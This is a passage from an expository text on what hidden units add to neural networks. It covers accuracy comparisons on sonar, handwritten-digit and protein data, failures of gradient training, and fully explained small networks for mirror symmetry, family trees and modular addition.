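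Minsky and Papert doubted that this success would carry over to harder geometric problems. They conjectured that deciding connectedness would take an impractically large number of hidden units, but they had no proof, and wrote of such multilayer machines that "we do not understand them very well". Rumelhart and colleagues describe the lack of a good way to train these machines as the real obstacle. For networks without hidden units, a simple learning rule is guaranteed to find a solution if there is one, but nobody had an equally powerful rule for networks with them. Backpropagation provided a rule that works in practice, but it is not guaranteed to find a solution.

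### Universal approximation

If the number of hidden units doesn't matter, one hidden layer is enough for any classification of black-and-white images. Use one hidden unit for each image that should get a yes. Set its weights to 1 on the image's black pixels and −1 on all the others, so that its weighted sum reaches the number of black pixels only for that exact image. The output then checks whether any hidden unit is on. (Minsky and Papert give this construction without the −1s, but then a unit also turns on for any larger figure that contains its own.)

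Each of this network's weight images would clearly show a complete picture. But the network is only a list of answers, so reading its weights would not explain what the images in a class have in common. The list could also be extremely long, since there are 2^784, or about 10^236, possible black-and-white images of MNIST's size.

The universal approximation theorem extends the idea to inputs and outputs that vary continuously. George Cybenko proved a version for sigmoid-like functions in 1989, and later work identified exactly which functions f are suitable. In its usual form:

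Let g be any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, such as images with every pixel between 0 and 1, and let ε be any positive number. If f is continuous and not a polynomial, there is a number m, and there are weights and biases for m hidden units, such that

| g(x) − Σ_j v_j f(w_j·x + b_j) | < ε

for every x in the set, where j runs from 1 to m.

With a single input, a sigmoid with a very large incoming weight is nearly a step, and its bias sets where the step occurs. Adding up steps of different heights gives a staircase that can follow any continuous curve. About 50 steps are enough to stay within 0.01 of the line g(x) = x between 0 and 1. The proof is harder with many inputs, because each hidden unit varies along only one direction.

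The condition on f matters. If f(z) = z², for example, the output is a quadratic function of the pixels no matter how many hidden units there are.

The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. It gives no value for m, which may be extremely large. It guarantees that good weights exist, but not that training will find them. Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent in a network with hidden units can get stuck in a local minimum, where every small change makes the error worse, but they report that this seldom mattered in their experiments. The theorem also starts from a known function g, whereas training starts from a limited number of examples, so the theorem does not guarantee good results on new images.

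The universal approximation theorem also doesn't require the hidden units to mean anything. In the staircase construction, each unit marks a point that x has passed, and the points are wherever approximating the curve requires a step. The theorem can't explain why a network with 30 hidden units classifies digits well or what those units encode, although people sometimes cite it as the reason hidden layers work.

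### No single weight for each pixel

The last step of a network with one hidden layer is still a single-layer network, with the hidden activations as its inputs. Each outgoing weight in V therefore has a fixed effect on a digit's score, regardless of the other units' activations.

In a network with a hidden layer, the effect of one pixel on the output can depend on the values of other pixels. In the XOR network, changing x1 from 0 to 1 turns the output on if x2 is 0 and off if x2 is 1, so whether x1 is evidence for or against an output of 1 depends on x2. Averaging over the two cases gives an effect of zero, which would wrongly suggest that x1 is irrelevant.

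For a smooth f, the effect of a very small change in pixel i on the score for digit k is

Σ_j V_kj × f′(z_j) × W_ji

where z_j is the weighted sum plus bias of hidden unit j, and f′ is the slope of f. In a single-layer network the corresponding number is just the weight from pixel i to digit k. Here V and W are fixed after training, but the slopes depend on z, and so on every pixel in the image.

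ReLU units make this easy to picture, because the slope is 1 for a unit that is on and 0 for one that is off. For any one image, a person can delete the units that are off, multiply out the remaining weights, and get a table of 7,840 pixel weights, which can be drawn as ten templates. With the biases included, this table gives exactly the network's scores. But it holds only for images that turn on the same set of hidden units, and 30 units have about a billion (2^30) possible on-off combinations.

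## How much accuracy hidden units add

Measuring how much a hidden layer helps on real data requires training networks with and without one and comparing their test scores.

### Rocks and metal cylinders

Gorman and Sejnowski (1988) made one of the best-known early comparisons, in *Analysis of Hidden Units in a Layered Network Trained to Classify Sonar Targets*. Their networks were trained to tell whether a sonar echo came from a metal cylinder or a rock of roughly the same shape. The 208 echoes, 111 from the cylinder and 97 from rocks, were recorded from many angles. Each echo is a list of 60 numbers between 0 and 1, each giving the energy in one frequency band.

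*Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks*, the notes Scott Fahlman maintained with the public copy of the data, describes how Gorman and Sejnowski trained their networks. The networks had two outputs and 0, 2, 3, 6, 12 or 24 hidden units. Gorman and Sejnowski trained each one for 300 passes through the training echoes and repeated this ten times from different random starting weights.

In one series of experiments, they divided the echoes at random into 13 groups of 16 and tested on each group after training on the other 12. A few of these splits gave poor results, presumably because the test group contained angles that were rare in the training data. So they ran another series with a single split into two halves of 104 echoes, chosen to have similar angles. The data didn't record the angles in detail, so they sorted the echoes into clusters of similar ones and divided each cluster between the halves.

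The table gives the percentage of echoes that the networks classified correctly, with the standard deviation of the test scores:

| Hidden units | Random splits, training | Random splits, test | Balanced split, training | Balanced split, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.4 | 77.1 ± 8.3 | 79.3 | 73.1 ± 4.8 |
| 2 | 96.5 | 81.9 ± 6.2 | 96.2 | 85.7 ± 6.3 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 82.0 ± 7.3 | 98.1 | 87.6 ± 3.0 |
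| 6 | 99.7 | 83.5 ± 5.6 | 99.4 | 89.3 ± 2.4 |
| 12 | 99.8 | 84.7 ± 5.7 | 99.8 | 90.4 ± 1.8 |
| 24 | 99.8 | 84.5 ± 5.7 | 100.0 | 89.2 ± 1.4 |

Twelve hidden units add 7.6 percentage points of accuracy on the random splits and 17.3 on the balanced one. Most of the gain comes from the first two units, and going from 12 to 24 adds nothing.

The spreads for the random splits look large, but each test group has only 16 echoes, so one echo changes the score by 6.25 points. The spreads for the balanced split are smaller partly because they reflect only the ten random starts. All ten runs used the same 104 test echoes, and a different sample of that size could easily shift a 90 per cent score by another 3 points. A 17-point gap is still much too large to be due to chance.

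Three trained people also classified 100 echoes each by ear and got between 88 and 97 per cent right, so the best network was within the human range. But the listeners may have used information in the raw sound that is missing from the 60 numbers. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each echo the label of the most similar training echo, got 82.7 per cent right. This was well above the single-layer network, although the classifier learns no features.

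### A flat boundary that the training missed

It is doubtful that hidden units improve accuracy because no flat boundary separates rocks from cylinders. By Cover's formula, a flat boundary with 60 inputs and a bias can produce about 96 per cent of all labellings of 104 points in general position, yet the single-layer network got about 22 of its 104 training echoes wrong.

It also did better on the 192 training echoes of the random splits (89.4 per cent) than on the 104 of the balanced split (79.3 per cent), although a larger set should be harder to fit. The network may have had too little training on the balanced split. If the weights change after every echo, 300 passes amount to 31,200 training steps with 104 echoes and 57,600 with 192.

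Torres-Moreno and Gordon (2009), in *An optimal linear separator for the Sonar Signals Classification task*, give 60 weights and a bias that separate the training half of the sonar data without error. They give a second set for the test half and a third that separates all 208 echoes. In earlier work they had needed two hidden units to fit the training half, and they found the linear separator only after tuning their training method. Ruján, in *Playing Billiard in Version Space*, also found that all 208 echoes are linearly separable, using a different algorithm.

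The training half would almost certainly have been separable even with random labels. All 208 echoes together are also separable, and by Cover's formula the chance of that with random labels is less than one in a billion. So a flat boundary suits this problem, and Gorman and Sejnowski's networks didn't need a hidden layer to represent the right answers.

They might still have needed one to find good answers from 104 echoes. Many flat boundaries separate the training half perfectly, but they classify the test half differently. Ruján tried two ways of choosing among them. One takes the boundary with the widest empty gap between the classes. The other treats each possible list of weights as a point in space. Every training echo acts as a wall, with the weights that classify it correctly on one side. The walls enclose a region that contains all the perfect separators, and Ruján simulated a billiard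 ball bouncing inside it. The ball's average position is close to the centre of the region, so it is a kind of compromise between all the separators.

| Network | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden units, original training | 79.3 | 73.1 |
| No hidden units, widest gap (Ruján) | 100 | 77.5 |
| No hidden units (Torres-Moreno and Gordon) | 100 | 80.8 |
| No hidden units, billiard average (Ruján) | 100 | 83.4 |
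| 2 hidden units | 96.2 | 85.7 |
| 12 hidden units | 99.8 | 90.4 |

Better training of the single-layer network therefore closes about 10 points of the 17-point gap. The remaining 7 points are about seven echoes. Each score has a chance error of 3 or 4 points, so the remaining difference is weak evidence that the hidden layer produced a better boundary. The two scores may also come from different splits of the data, because Ruján describes taking every other echo and doesn't mention clusters.

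Accuracy depends on which half of the data the network trains on. When Ruján trained on the test half and tested on the training half, accuracy fell to 73.3 per cent. Torres-Moreno and Gordon got 24 of 104 echoes wrong with the halves swapped, compared with 20 in the usual arrangement.

Ruján finds it hard to understand how about a hundred training echoes could support 90 per cent accuracy in a network with 12 hidden units, since the theory he cites would require about ten times as many even without a hidden layer. But that theory gives guarantees for the worst case. In *Recognizing Hand-Printed Letters and Digits*, Martin and Pittman applied a similar estimate to their largest networks and found that they would need roughly a million training examples, though about 5,000 were enough in practice. Ruján's other worry, that people often adjust a network's settings after seeing its test scores,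 seems more serious. Even quoting the row for 12 hidden units slightly overstates how much the hidden layer helps, because that row is the best of six.

The separators also show that a perfect score is weak evidence about individual weights. The separators for the training half and the test half point more than 60 degrees apart. One frequency band has a weight of −1.95 in the training-half separator, 1.01 in the test-half separator, and −0.06 in the separator for all 208 echoes. A reader who saw only the first weight would take energy in that band as evidence for a cylinder, while one who saw only the second would take it as evidence for a rock.

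### How training can fail without hidden units

It may seem odd that gradient descent could miss a flat boundary, since Rosenblatt's older learning rule is guaranteed to find one if it exists. Wittner and Denker (1988), in *Strategies for Teaching Layered Networks Classification Tasks*, call it a "widespread misconception" that the delta rule has the same guarantee. The delta rule is gradient descent on the squared difference between a network's output and a target value. For one sigmoid output y with target t, it gives

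change in weight = η × (t − y) × y(1 − y) × x

The factor y(1 − y) is the slope of the sigmoid. Suppose the target is 1. If y is 0.5, the two middle factors multiply to 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. If y is 0.01, which is badly wrong, they multiply to 0.99 × 0.0099, or about 0.01. The worse mistake therefore changes the weights much less. Wittner and Denker construct a separable problem with two training points in which a point already on the correct side keeps outweighing one on the wrong side, so training never reaches a solution.

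The rule can also fail when an output can overshoot its target. If the target is 0.9 and the output is 0.99, the rule lowers the output even though the answer is right. Enough of these adjustments can outweigh the correction from a misclassified point. Brady, Raghavan and Slawny (1989), in *Back propagation fails to separate where perceptrons succeed*, constructed similar counterexamples, one with only four points in the plane.

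Wittner and Denker prove that gradient descent without hidden units will separate any linearly separable training set if the error function meets three conditions. It must never push a point in the wrong direction, must push every misclassified point with at least some fixed strength ε, and must have a lower limit. Suppose the signs of all the inputs in one class are flipped, so that a correct answer always means a positive weighted sum. Let w* be weights that separate the data, and let A be the smallest weighted sum that w* gives to any training point. While any point is misclassified, the weights move in the direction of w* at a speed of at least εA. The gradient therefore can't fade to zero, and the error falls at no less than a fixed rate. If some point always stayed misclassified, the error would eventually fall below its lower limit, so at some moment every point must be on the correct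 side.

The cross-entropy loss, −log p for the correct class, meets these conditions. It removes the slope from the formula and leaves η × (t − y) × x, so the badly wrong output above now gives a factor of 0.99. *Back propagation separates where perceptrons do* (Sontag and Sussmann, 1991) shows that squared error can also be fixed by counting outputs beyond the target as having no error. If the data are separable, a network without hidden units then has no local minima that aren't also global.

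It isn't clear which of these problems affected the sonar network. Gorman and Sejnowski treated errors below 0.2 as zero, so points that were already well classified didn't change the weights. That makes a false minimum less likely, so weak corrections and too few passes seem more likely causes. Hasenjäger and Ritter (1999) took up the same question in *Perceptron Learning Revisited*, comparing many training procedures on these data.

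Wittner and Denker think this kind of guarantee is probably impossible for networks with hidden units, because the signals that reach the lower weights can still fade. Yet in the sonar study, networks trained by the same procedure misclassified about 22 echoes with no hidden units and about 4 with two. The hidden layer helped partly by giving the procedure a problem it could solve.

### Small digits drawn with a mouse

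LeCun's 1989 report *Generalization and network design strategies* compares networks that all fit their training data, so failed training can't explain the differences between them. According to the encyclopedia article *LeNet*, the data began as 120 drawings, 12 of each digit, made with a mouse on a 16-by-13-pixel grid. Placing each drawing at four horizontal positions gave 480 16-by-16-pixel images. LeCun used 320 for training and 160 for testing.

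Net-1 had no hidden units and classified 80.0 per cent of the test images correctly. Net-2 had 12 hidden units, each connected to every pixel, and classified 87.0 per cent correctly, or about 11 more of the 160 test images. Both networks classified all the training images correctly. Since Net-1 did this without hidden units, the classes in the training data were linearly separable, as in the sonar study.

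These scores mostly measure how well the networks recognize a familiar drawing in a new position, not how well they read unfamiliar handwriting. If the images were split at random within each digit, about 97 per cent of the test images had a shifted copy of the same drawing in the training set. Recognizing a shifted drawing is difficult for a network in which each weight applies to one fixed pixel.

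LeCun's other networks built this knowledge of the problem into their connections. In Net-5, each unit in the two hidden layers looks at a small patch, and units looking at different patches share the same weights. It reached 98.4 per cent accuracy with 1,060 independent parameters, whereas Net-2 has 3,214. In these networks, the way LeCun connected the hidden units affected accuracy more than simply having them.

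### MNIST with no, tens and hundreds of hidden units

The table compares MNIST results from *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) with later ones. All the networks have at most one hidden layer and use undistorted images. Because the test set has 10,000 images, chance accounts for only about a quarter of a percentage point in any score.

| Hidden units | Adjustable numbers | Test accuracy in 1998 (%) | Later test accuracy (%) |
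|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,850 | 88.0 | 92.5 |
| 30 | 23,860 | | 95.4 |
| 100 | 79,510 | | 96.6 |
| 300 | 238,510 | 95.3 | |
| 800 | 636,010 | | 98.4 |
| 1,000 | 795,010 | 95.5 | |

Baek and colleagues got the later figure for no hidden units, using softmax. The figures for 30 and 100 units come from the textbook Neural Networks and Deep Learning. Anyone can rerun its short program, but these figures are the best scores during training, and some runs do worse. The MNIST web page lists the result for 800 units, which dates from 2003.

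In the later figures, 30 hidden units reduce the number of errors from about 750 to 460, and 800 units reduce it to 160. A poorly trained baseline partly explains the sonar result, but it can't explain this large improvement, because the baseline's accuracy here, 92.5 per cent, is close to the best that people get from single-layer networks on plain MNIST pixels.

The training method also affects accuracy. A single-layer network scored 4.5 points higher in the later result than in 1998, although the functions it can represent had not changed. The textbook's network with 30 hidden units does about as well as one with 1,000 did in 1998. The textbook's 100-unit network later reaches 97.9 per cent on a separate set of validation images when it is trained with the cross-entropy loss and a penalty on large weights. That improvement is slightly larger than the one from increasing the hidden units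 from 30 to 100. An accuracy figure for 100 hidden units therefore means little without the training details.

Martin and Pittman found that increasing the number of hidden units from 50 to 170 or 383 had a negligible effect on test accuracy, while adding training images helped a great deal. They trained the networks on digits from bank cheques, and the number of parameters ranged from 18,560 to 142,103. Their best networks misread about 4 per cent of the digits, and a person who tried the same test images misread 3.4 per cent. Results for handwritten capital letters followed the same pattern. Martin and Pittman usually stopped training once the error on the training images reached 2 or 3 per cent, which may have kept the larger networks from overfitting. They didn't report a network with no hidden units, so their results show the effect of the hidden layer's size but not the effect of having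 one.

### Problems where hidden units add little

*Predicting the secondary structure of globular proteins using neural network models* (Qian and Sejnowski, 1988) describes a network trained to predict the local shape of a protein. The input was a window of 13 amino acids from the protein's chain, and the network classified the middle one as belonging to a helix, a sheet or neither. With 40 hidden units it got about 63 per cent right on new proteins, and a network with no hidden units came within about a percentage point of that. Adding a second network that took the first one's predictions as input raised the accuracy to 64.3 per cent.

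They concluded that no method using only local information was likely to do much better on proteins unlike those in the training set. If so, the input limited accuracy, because a helix or sheet can depend on parts of the chain far outside the window, and hidden units can't supply that missing information. The small difference also suggests that most of what their networks could learn from the window was a sum of separate contributions from each amino acid, which a single-layer network can represent.

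In *Handwritten digit recognition by neural networks with single-layer training*, Knerr, Personnaz and Dreyfus (1992) showed another way to improve on ten templates for digits. They used a separate flat boundary for each pair of digits, such as 3s and 5s or 3s and 8s, for 45 boundaries in all. They reported results comparable to those of more complex networks on two datasets, one of about 8,700 European digits and one of about 9,000 digits from US mail.

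An ordinary single-layer network also has a boundary for every pair of digits, but the boundaries aren't independent. The one between 3 and 5 depends on w_3 − w_5, which equals (w_3 − w_8) + (w_8 − w_5), so the weight differences for the other two pairs determine its direction. Training each pair separately removes this constraint. For MNIST-sized images, it also increases the number of parameters from 7,850 to 45 × 785 = 35,325.

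The 45 units could be called a hidden layer, since they sit between the pixels and the final answer. A person chose each unit's task and gave it labels to learn from, so nobody has to work out afterwards what the unit for 3s and 5s is for. That unit's response to a 7 can be anything, because its training data had no 7s. The gain on MNIST is modest. LeCun and colleagues report 92.4 per cent accuracy for a pairwise classifier, about the same as a single-layer network with softmax and well below a network with 30 trained hidden units.

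### Hidden units that learn nothing

A network can also gain accuracy from hidden units whose incoming weights never change. Patrikar (2020), in *Multi-Activation Hidden Units for Neural Networks with Random Weights*, tested networks of this kind, which resemble Rosenblatt's perceptron with its fixed middle layer. The program sets the incoming weights once and then computes all the outgoing weights in a single step:

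V = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹ HᵀT

H is a table of hidden activations with one row per training image, T is the table of correct answers, Hᵀ is H with its rows and columns swapped, and I is a table with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. V is laid out here with one row per hidden unit. The formula gives the outgoing weights that minimize the squared error plus a small penalty on large weights, which Patrikar set with λ = 0.01. The method does not use the error to adjust the incoming weights.

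Patrikar's network with 7,000 hidden units averaged 98.76 per cent accuracy on MNIST over 25 random starts, higher than the 98.4 per cent from 800 trained hidden units. It has about 5.5 million incoming weights, which are fixed, and trains only its 70,000 outgoing weights. That is fewer than the total number of weights in the textbook's network with 100 hidden units. Applying two different functions f to each weighted sum raised the accuracy to 98.96 per cent but added another 70,000 outgoing weights.

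In the MNIST experiment, Patrikar used "shaped" incoming weights instead of purely random ones because they give better accuracy. The shaping follows a 2015 method by McDonnell and colleagues, in which it can mean restricting each unit to a random patch of the image or building its weights from random combinations of training images. Both give the weights some information about images or digits before training starts. The result therefore shows that the hidden units don't have to learn from their errors, but not that purely random weights would do as well with 7,000 units.

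Accuracy is a poor test of whether hidden units have learned features. If a network with a hidden layer beats a well-trained single-layer network, the nonlinear hidden layer is helping on that task. But 7,000 untrained hidden units can also help, because they give the output layer many different nonlinear functions of the pixels to combine. To show that training the hidden units improved accuracy, one would have to compare them with the same number of untrained ones.

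The sizes of the networks offer some indirect evidence that training makes each hidden unit more useful to the output layer. Patrikar calls it a known drawback that networks with untrained hidden units need so many of them, whereas 100 trained units are enough for about 97 per cent accuracy on MNIST. The test score doesn't show why a unit is useful, though. The unit could detect a loop at the top of a digit, or it could respond to an assortment of strokes that happens to correct the mistakes of the other 99.

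## Small networks whose hidden units have been fully explained

In a few small networks, people have worked out how the hidden units produce every answer. The tasks are much simpler than reading digits, but the results show what a full explanation looks like.

### Detecting mirror symmetry

Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a string of six 0s and 1s is symmetric, meaning that it reads the same in both directions, as 101101 does. The network has six inputs, two sigmoid hidden units and one output, which should be close to 1 for symmetric strings and close to 0 for all others. As with XOR, a single-layer network can't do this, because whether a 1 in the first position is evidence for or against symmetry depends on the last position.

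After 1,425 passes through all 64 possible strings, the network had these weights:

| | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | x5 | x6 | Weight to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 14.2 | −3.6 | 7.2 | −7.2 | 3.6 | −14.2 | −8.8 |
| Unit B | −14.2 | 3.6 | −7.1 | 7.1 | −3.6 | 14.2 | −8.8 |

The output bias is 6.4, and both hidden biases are negative. With these weights, any hidden bias between −2.4 and −0.6 gives the right answer on all 64 strings. The examples here use −1.1.

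For the symmetric string 101101, unit A's weighted sum is 14.2 + 7.2 − 7.2 − 14.2 = 0, and unit B's is also 0. Only the bias is left, so each unit has an activation of about 0.25. The output unit's sum is 6.4 − 8.8 × 0.25 − 8.8 × 0.25 = 2.0, which the sigmoid turns into 0.88, so the answer is "symmetric".

Changing the third digit gives 100101. Unit A's sum is now 14.2 − 7.2 − 14.2 = −7.2, and unit B's is −14.2 + 7.1 + 14.2 = 7.1. With the bias added, unit A is off and unit B has an activation of 0.998. The output's sum is 6.4 − 8.8 × 0.998 = −2.4, which the sigmoid turns into 0.08, so the answer is "not symmetric".

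The weights on mirror positions are equal and opposite, so they cancel whenever the two digits match. Each unit's sum therefore depends only on three differences, d1 = x1 − x6, d2 = x2 − x5 and d3 = x3 − x4, each of which is −1, 0 or 1. Divided by 3.6, unit A's sum is approximately

4·d1 − d2 + 2·d3

The total is 0 only if all three differences are 0. If d2 is 1 or −1, the total is odd. If d2 is 0, the total can be 0 only if d3 = −2·d1, and the allowed values satisfy this only when d1 and d3 are both 0. So every asymmetric string gives unit A a sum clearly above or below zero. A sum below zero turns unit A further off, but unit B then has a sum above zero and comes on.

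Weights of equal size would fail. With 1, −1 and 1 in place of 4, −1 and 2, the string 110000 would give 1 − 1 = 0, and the network would classify it as symmetric. A ratio of 1:2:3 would fail too, because 1 + 2 = 3. The ratio 2:3:4 also works, but 1:2:4 uses the smallest weights for a given gap between the symmetric strings and the rest. The doubling also extends to longer strings, with 1:2:4:8 for eight digits. This explains a result that surprised Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams in their 1985 report, that two hidden units were enough for strings of every length they tried.

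The explanation predicts that it doesn't matter which pair of positions gets which size of weight. From the outside in, the sizes are 14.2, 3.6 and 7.2 in the network above, and about 3.2, 6.2 and 12.5 in the 1985 report. The same argument explains both networks, although the sizes are in a different order.

*6-bit symmetry / palindrome detection*, a modern rerun of the experiment, used 30 random starts and inputs of −1 and 1. Twenty of the networks classified every string correctly, and 17 of those had the ratio 1:2:4 in some order. The other three had a somewhat different ratio that also works. Four of the failed networks answered "not symmetric" to every string, which is right 87.5 per cent of the time because only 8 of the 64 strings are symmetric. The remaining six stopped improving between 90 and 94 per cent. On this task, scores this high don't show that a network compares mirror digits.

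Training also produced the counting solution to parity described earlier. In one run from the 1985 report, with four inputs and four hidden units, the number of active hidden units equalled the number of 0s in the input instead of the number of 1s.

### Nationality, generation and branch

The family-tree network is larger, and its explanation is much less complete. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt", it should turn on the outputs for Colin's two aunts. It has three hidden layers, with 12, 12 and 6 units. In the first hidden layer, six units are connected only to the 24 person inputs, and the other six only to the 12 relationship inputs.

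In Hinton's (1986) *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, person unit 1 encodes nationality, unit 2 encodes generation and unit 6 encodes branch of the family. Most of the other person units do not encode nationality, so their activations are nearly the same for an English person and the matching Italian. Unit 2 has an intermediate activation for the middle generation. None of the six person units encodes the person's sex. According to Hinton, this is because the relationship already determines the sex of the answer (an aunt is always a woman), so the sex of the first person adds no information. One of the six relationship units does encode the sex of the answer.

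That accounts for 4 of the 30 hidden units. The 1986 papers don't explain what person units 3, 4 and 5 encode. They also don't explain five of the relationship units or any of the 18 units in the later layers.

The network must use more than the three named features of a person to identify husbands correctly. The middle generation of the English tree has three married women, Margaret, Victoria and Jennifer, each with a different husband. They share a nationality and a generation, and there are only two branches, so at least two of the women have the same three features. If the network used only those features, it would give both women the same answer.

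The two trees contain 104 true statements, such as "Colin has aunt Jennifer". Hinton trained the network on 100 of them and tested it on the other four, then repeated this from a new random start. The network got all four right in one run and three in the other. An answer counted as correct if the right person's output was above 0.5 and the other 23 outputs were below 0.5. In the training data, the person in each test question had never occurred with the correct answer. Direct correlations between people would therefore have pointed away from that answer, so the network had to use structure that the statements share.

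This is good evidence that the network learned something general about the trees, although the test had only four questions. It is weaker evidence for the labels on individual units, because a network could pass the test even if "generation" described unit 2 poorly. Hinton also added weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, to make the weights easier to interpret.

### Addition on a clock

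Modular addition is addition that wraps round at some number p. On a 12-hour clock, for instance, 9 + 5 is 2. A network for this task has one set of p inputs for the first number, a, and another for the second number, b. In each set, the input matching the number's value is 1 and the rest are 0, so a hidden unit's weighted sum has only two nonzero terms, the weight for a and the weight for b. Each hidden unit has two lists of p incoming weights, and in trained networks each list forms a cosine wave when plotted.

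Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, gave a formula for a complete set of weights. Each hidden unit has a frequency k, the number of full waves that fit into its list of weights. With ω = 2πk/p, its weights are:

weight from a = cos(ωa + φ)

weight from b = cos(ωb + ψ)

weight to answer c = cos(ωc + φ + ψ)

The phases φ and ψ shift the waves sideways, and each unit has its own random pair. The outgoing wave's phase is always the sum of the two incoming phases.

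In Gromov's derivation the function f squares the weighted sum. Write A for ωa + φ and B for ωb + ψ. The activation is then

(cos A + cos B)² = cos²A + cos²B + 2 cos A cos B

A standard identity turns the last term into cos(A + B) + cos(A − B). Since A + B equals ω(a + b) + φ + ψ, cos(A + B) depends on a and b only through their sum. Squaring therefore produces this dependence on the sum even though the unit has separate weights for a and b. Adding p to the sum shifts the cosine by k full turns and leaves its value unchanged, so cos(A + B) already accounts for the wrapping.

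The unit's contribution to the score for answer c is its activation times the outgoing weight. For the useful term, this gives

cos(A + B) × cos(ωc + φ + ψ) = ½ cos(ω(a + b − c)) + ½ cos(ω(a + b + c) + 2φ + 2ψ)

The first part of the product no longer contains the phases. Every other part still contains a random phase, as *To grok or not to grok* (2023) also shows. Across many units, those other parts are positive about as often as negative, so they mostly cancel. The first part is the same for every unit with the same frequency, and it is largest when c is the correct answer.

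With a single frequency, the correct answer would score only slightly higher than the closest wrong answers. If p is 97 and k is 1, a wrong answer next to the correct one gets 99.8 per cent of the correct answer's score. Adding the scores from different frequencies widens the gap. For p = 5 there are two different frequencies, so the correct answer scores 1 + 1 = 2 and every wrong answer scores 0.309 − 0.809 = −0.5. For p = 97 there are 48 frequencies, so the correct answer scores 48 and every wrong answer still scores −0.5.

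Gromov put these weights directly into a network, without training, and it reached 100 per cent accuracy once it had enough hidden units. Gromov also trained networks from random weights on about half of the possible pairs. Their weights became approximate cosine waves, and the outgoing phase was usually close to the sum of the two incoming ones. The trained networks needed fewer units than the formula did to reach perfect accuracy, because training can produce phases that cancel better than random ones.

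In these networks, accuracy on new pairs jumps long after the network has learned all its training pairs, an effect known as grokking. Gromov found no periodic structure in the weights before the jump, so someone who examined them as soon as training accuracy reached 100 per cent could have missed this structure.

### Checks and corrections from 2025 and 2026

Gromov's derivation relies on an activation function that squares its input, whereas most networks use ReLU. Gromov tested other activation functions in experiments but had no proof for them. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that in a ReLU network with cosine weights and random phases, the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of hidden units grows.

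*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang et al., 2026) gives the fullest account so far of what a trained network does. The network had 512 ReLU units and was trained to add modulo 23 on all 529 pairs of numbers. Each unit ended up with a single frequency, and all 11 possible frequencies occurred. When ReLU was replaced without retraining, accuracy stayed at 100 per cent with z², z⁴ and |z|, but fell to about 4 per cent with z or z³, the rate expected from guessing among 23 answers.

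ReLU(z) equals ½z + ½|z|. Because the phases are spread evenly, the ½z terms cancel across the units, and ½|z| takes the place of squaring in the derivation. The explanation predicts which changes to the network will be harmless and which will ruin it, so making those changes is a demanding test.

He and colleagues also found that the network's scores contain errors. Their network applies the same incoming weights to both numbers, so ψ equals φ and the outgoing phase is 2φ. A second part of the product then loses its phase. The term cos²A contains ½ cos(2ωa + 2φ), and multiplying this by the outgoing weight gives

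½ cos(2ωa + 2φ) × cos(ωc + 2φ) = ¼ cos(ω(2a − c)) + ¼ cos(ω(2a + c) + 4φ)

The first term on the right doesn't cancel, and it is largest when c = 2a. The same happens for b, with a peak at c = 2b. For 3 + 8, the network gives its highest score to 11 and raises the scores for 6 and 16 by half as much. It still answers correctly because softmax assigns a probability near 1 to the top score when its lead is large enough. In Gromov's formula the two numbers have independent phases, so these false peaks also cancel.

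They also modify Gromov's account of the period before grokking. In their experiments, the waves were already growing while the network was only memorizing its training pairs, but each unit mixed several frequencies. Weight decay later removed all but the strongest frequency in each unit. The frequency that remains depends on the unit's random starting weights, which contain a little of every frequency. A frequency that starts out large, with its phases nearly matched, outgrows the others. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) studies inputs in which some frequencies are stronger than others, and in that case the network learns the strongest first.

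A theorem by Morwani and colleagues, restated in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), addresses why training finds cosines. It applies to networks that use squaring and have at least 4(p − 1) hidden units, and it describes those with the largest possible margin. The margin is the lead of the correct answer over the best wrong one for a given size of weights. In these networks, each hidden unit must have a single frequency and matching phases, and every frequency must occur in at least one unit. Cosines are therefore the best solution by this standard. But He and colleagues point out that the theorem measures the size of the weights in an unusual way, so it doesn't fully explain what ordinary training does.

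Researchers now routinely read the waves from the weights. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) studies a network with 256 ReLU units and p = 97. It applies a Fourier transform to each unit's weights, which rewrites them as a sum of cosines and gives the phase of the largest one. The same waves can occur in networks trained on broader tasks. In *Assign and Add* (2026), one unit's weighted sums across all pairs of numbers match Gromov's formula almost perfectly, although a single unit is weak evidence about the rest of that model.

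Even in a network that follows the formula exactly, no hidden unit responds only to the sum. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) defines a "Fourier fraction", the share of the variation in the hidden activations that depends only on a + b. For Gromov's squared cosines, the fraction is 0.4. The activation has four varying terms, ½ cos 2A, ½ cos 2B, cos(A + B) and cos(A − B), with average squares of 1/8, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/2. Only cos(A + B) depends on the sum alone, and it contributes 0.5 of the total 1.25. The other 60 per cent of a unit's variation has to cancel against that of other units, so the complete explanation covers the units as a group.

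### What made these explanations possible

In each of these tasks, people could state the rule before they looked at the weights. Someone who knows that the answer depends on a + b can search a unit's activation for a term that depends on that sum. But knowing the rule isn't always enough, since Gromov's networks also learned modular multiplication and Gromov had no formula for those weights.

Cosines can be reused for multiplication in at least one way. Modulo 7, the numbers 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5 are the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵. Multiplying two of them adds the exponents, so 2 × 6 = 3² × 3³ = 3⁵ = 5, which is the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. For any prime p, a network could multiply nonzero numbers modulo p by using cosine waves over the exponents. Those waves would look irregular if plotted in the usual order 1, 2, 3 and so on, so a person would have to reorder the inputs by exponent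 before the weights made sense.

Networks with few hidden units are also easier to interpret. *Learning Internal Representations*, the book version of the 1985 report, says that hidden units are more often "not readily interpreted", especially when a network has more of them than it needs. It describes networks that add two binary numbers between 0 and 3. Two hidden units are enough, one for each carry. But with only two, training failed about half the time, and the network output 4 for 3 + 3. With a third unit, training always succeeded, but the units no longer stood for carries. In one run, the first unit was on when the sum was below 2, another was on when neither number was odd, and the remaining unit was on under conditions the chapter calls "more complex".

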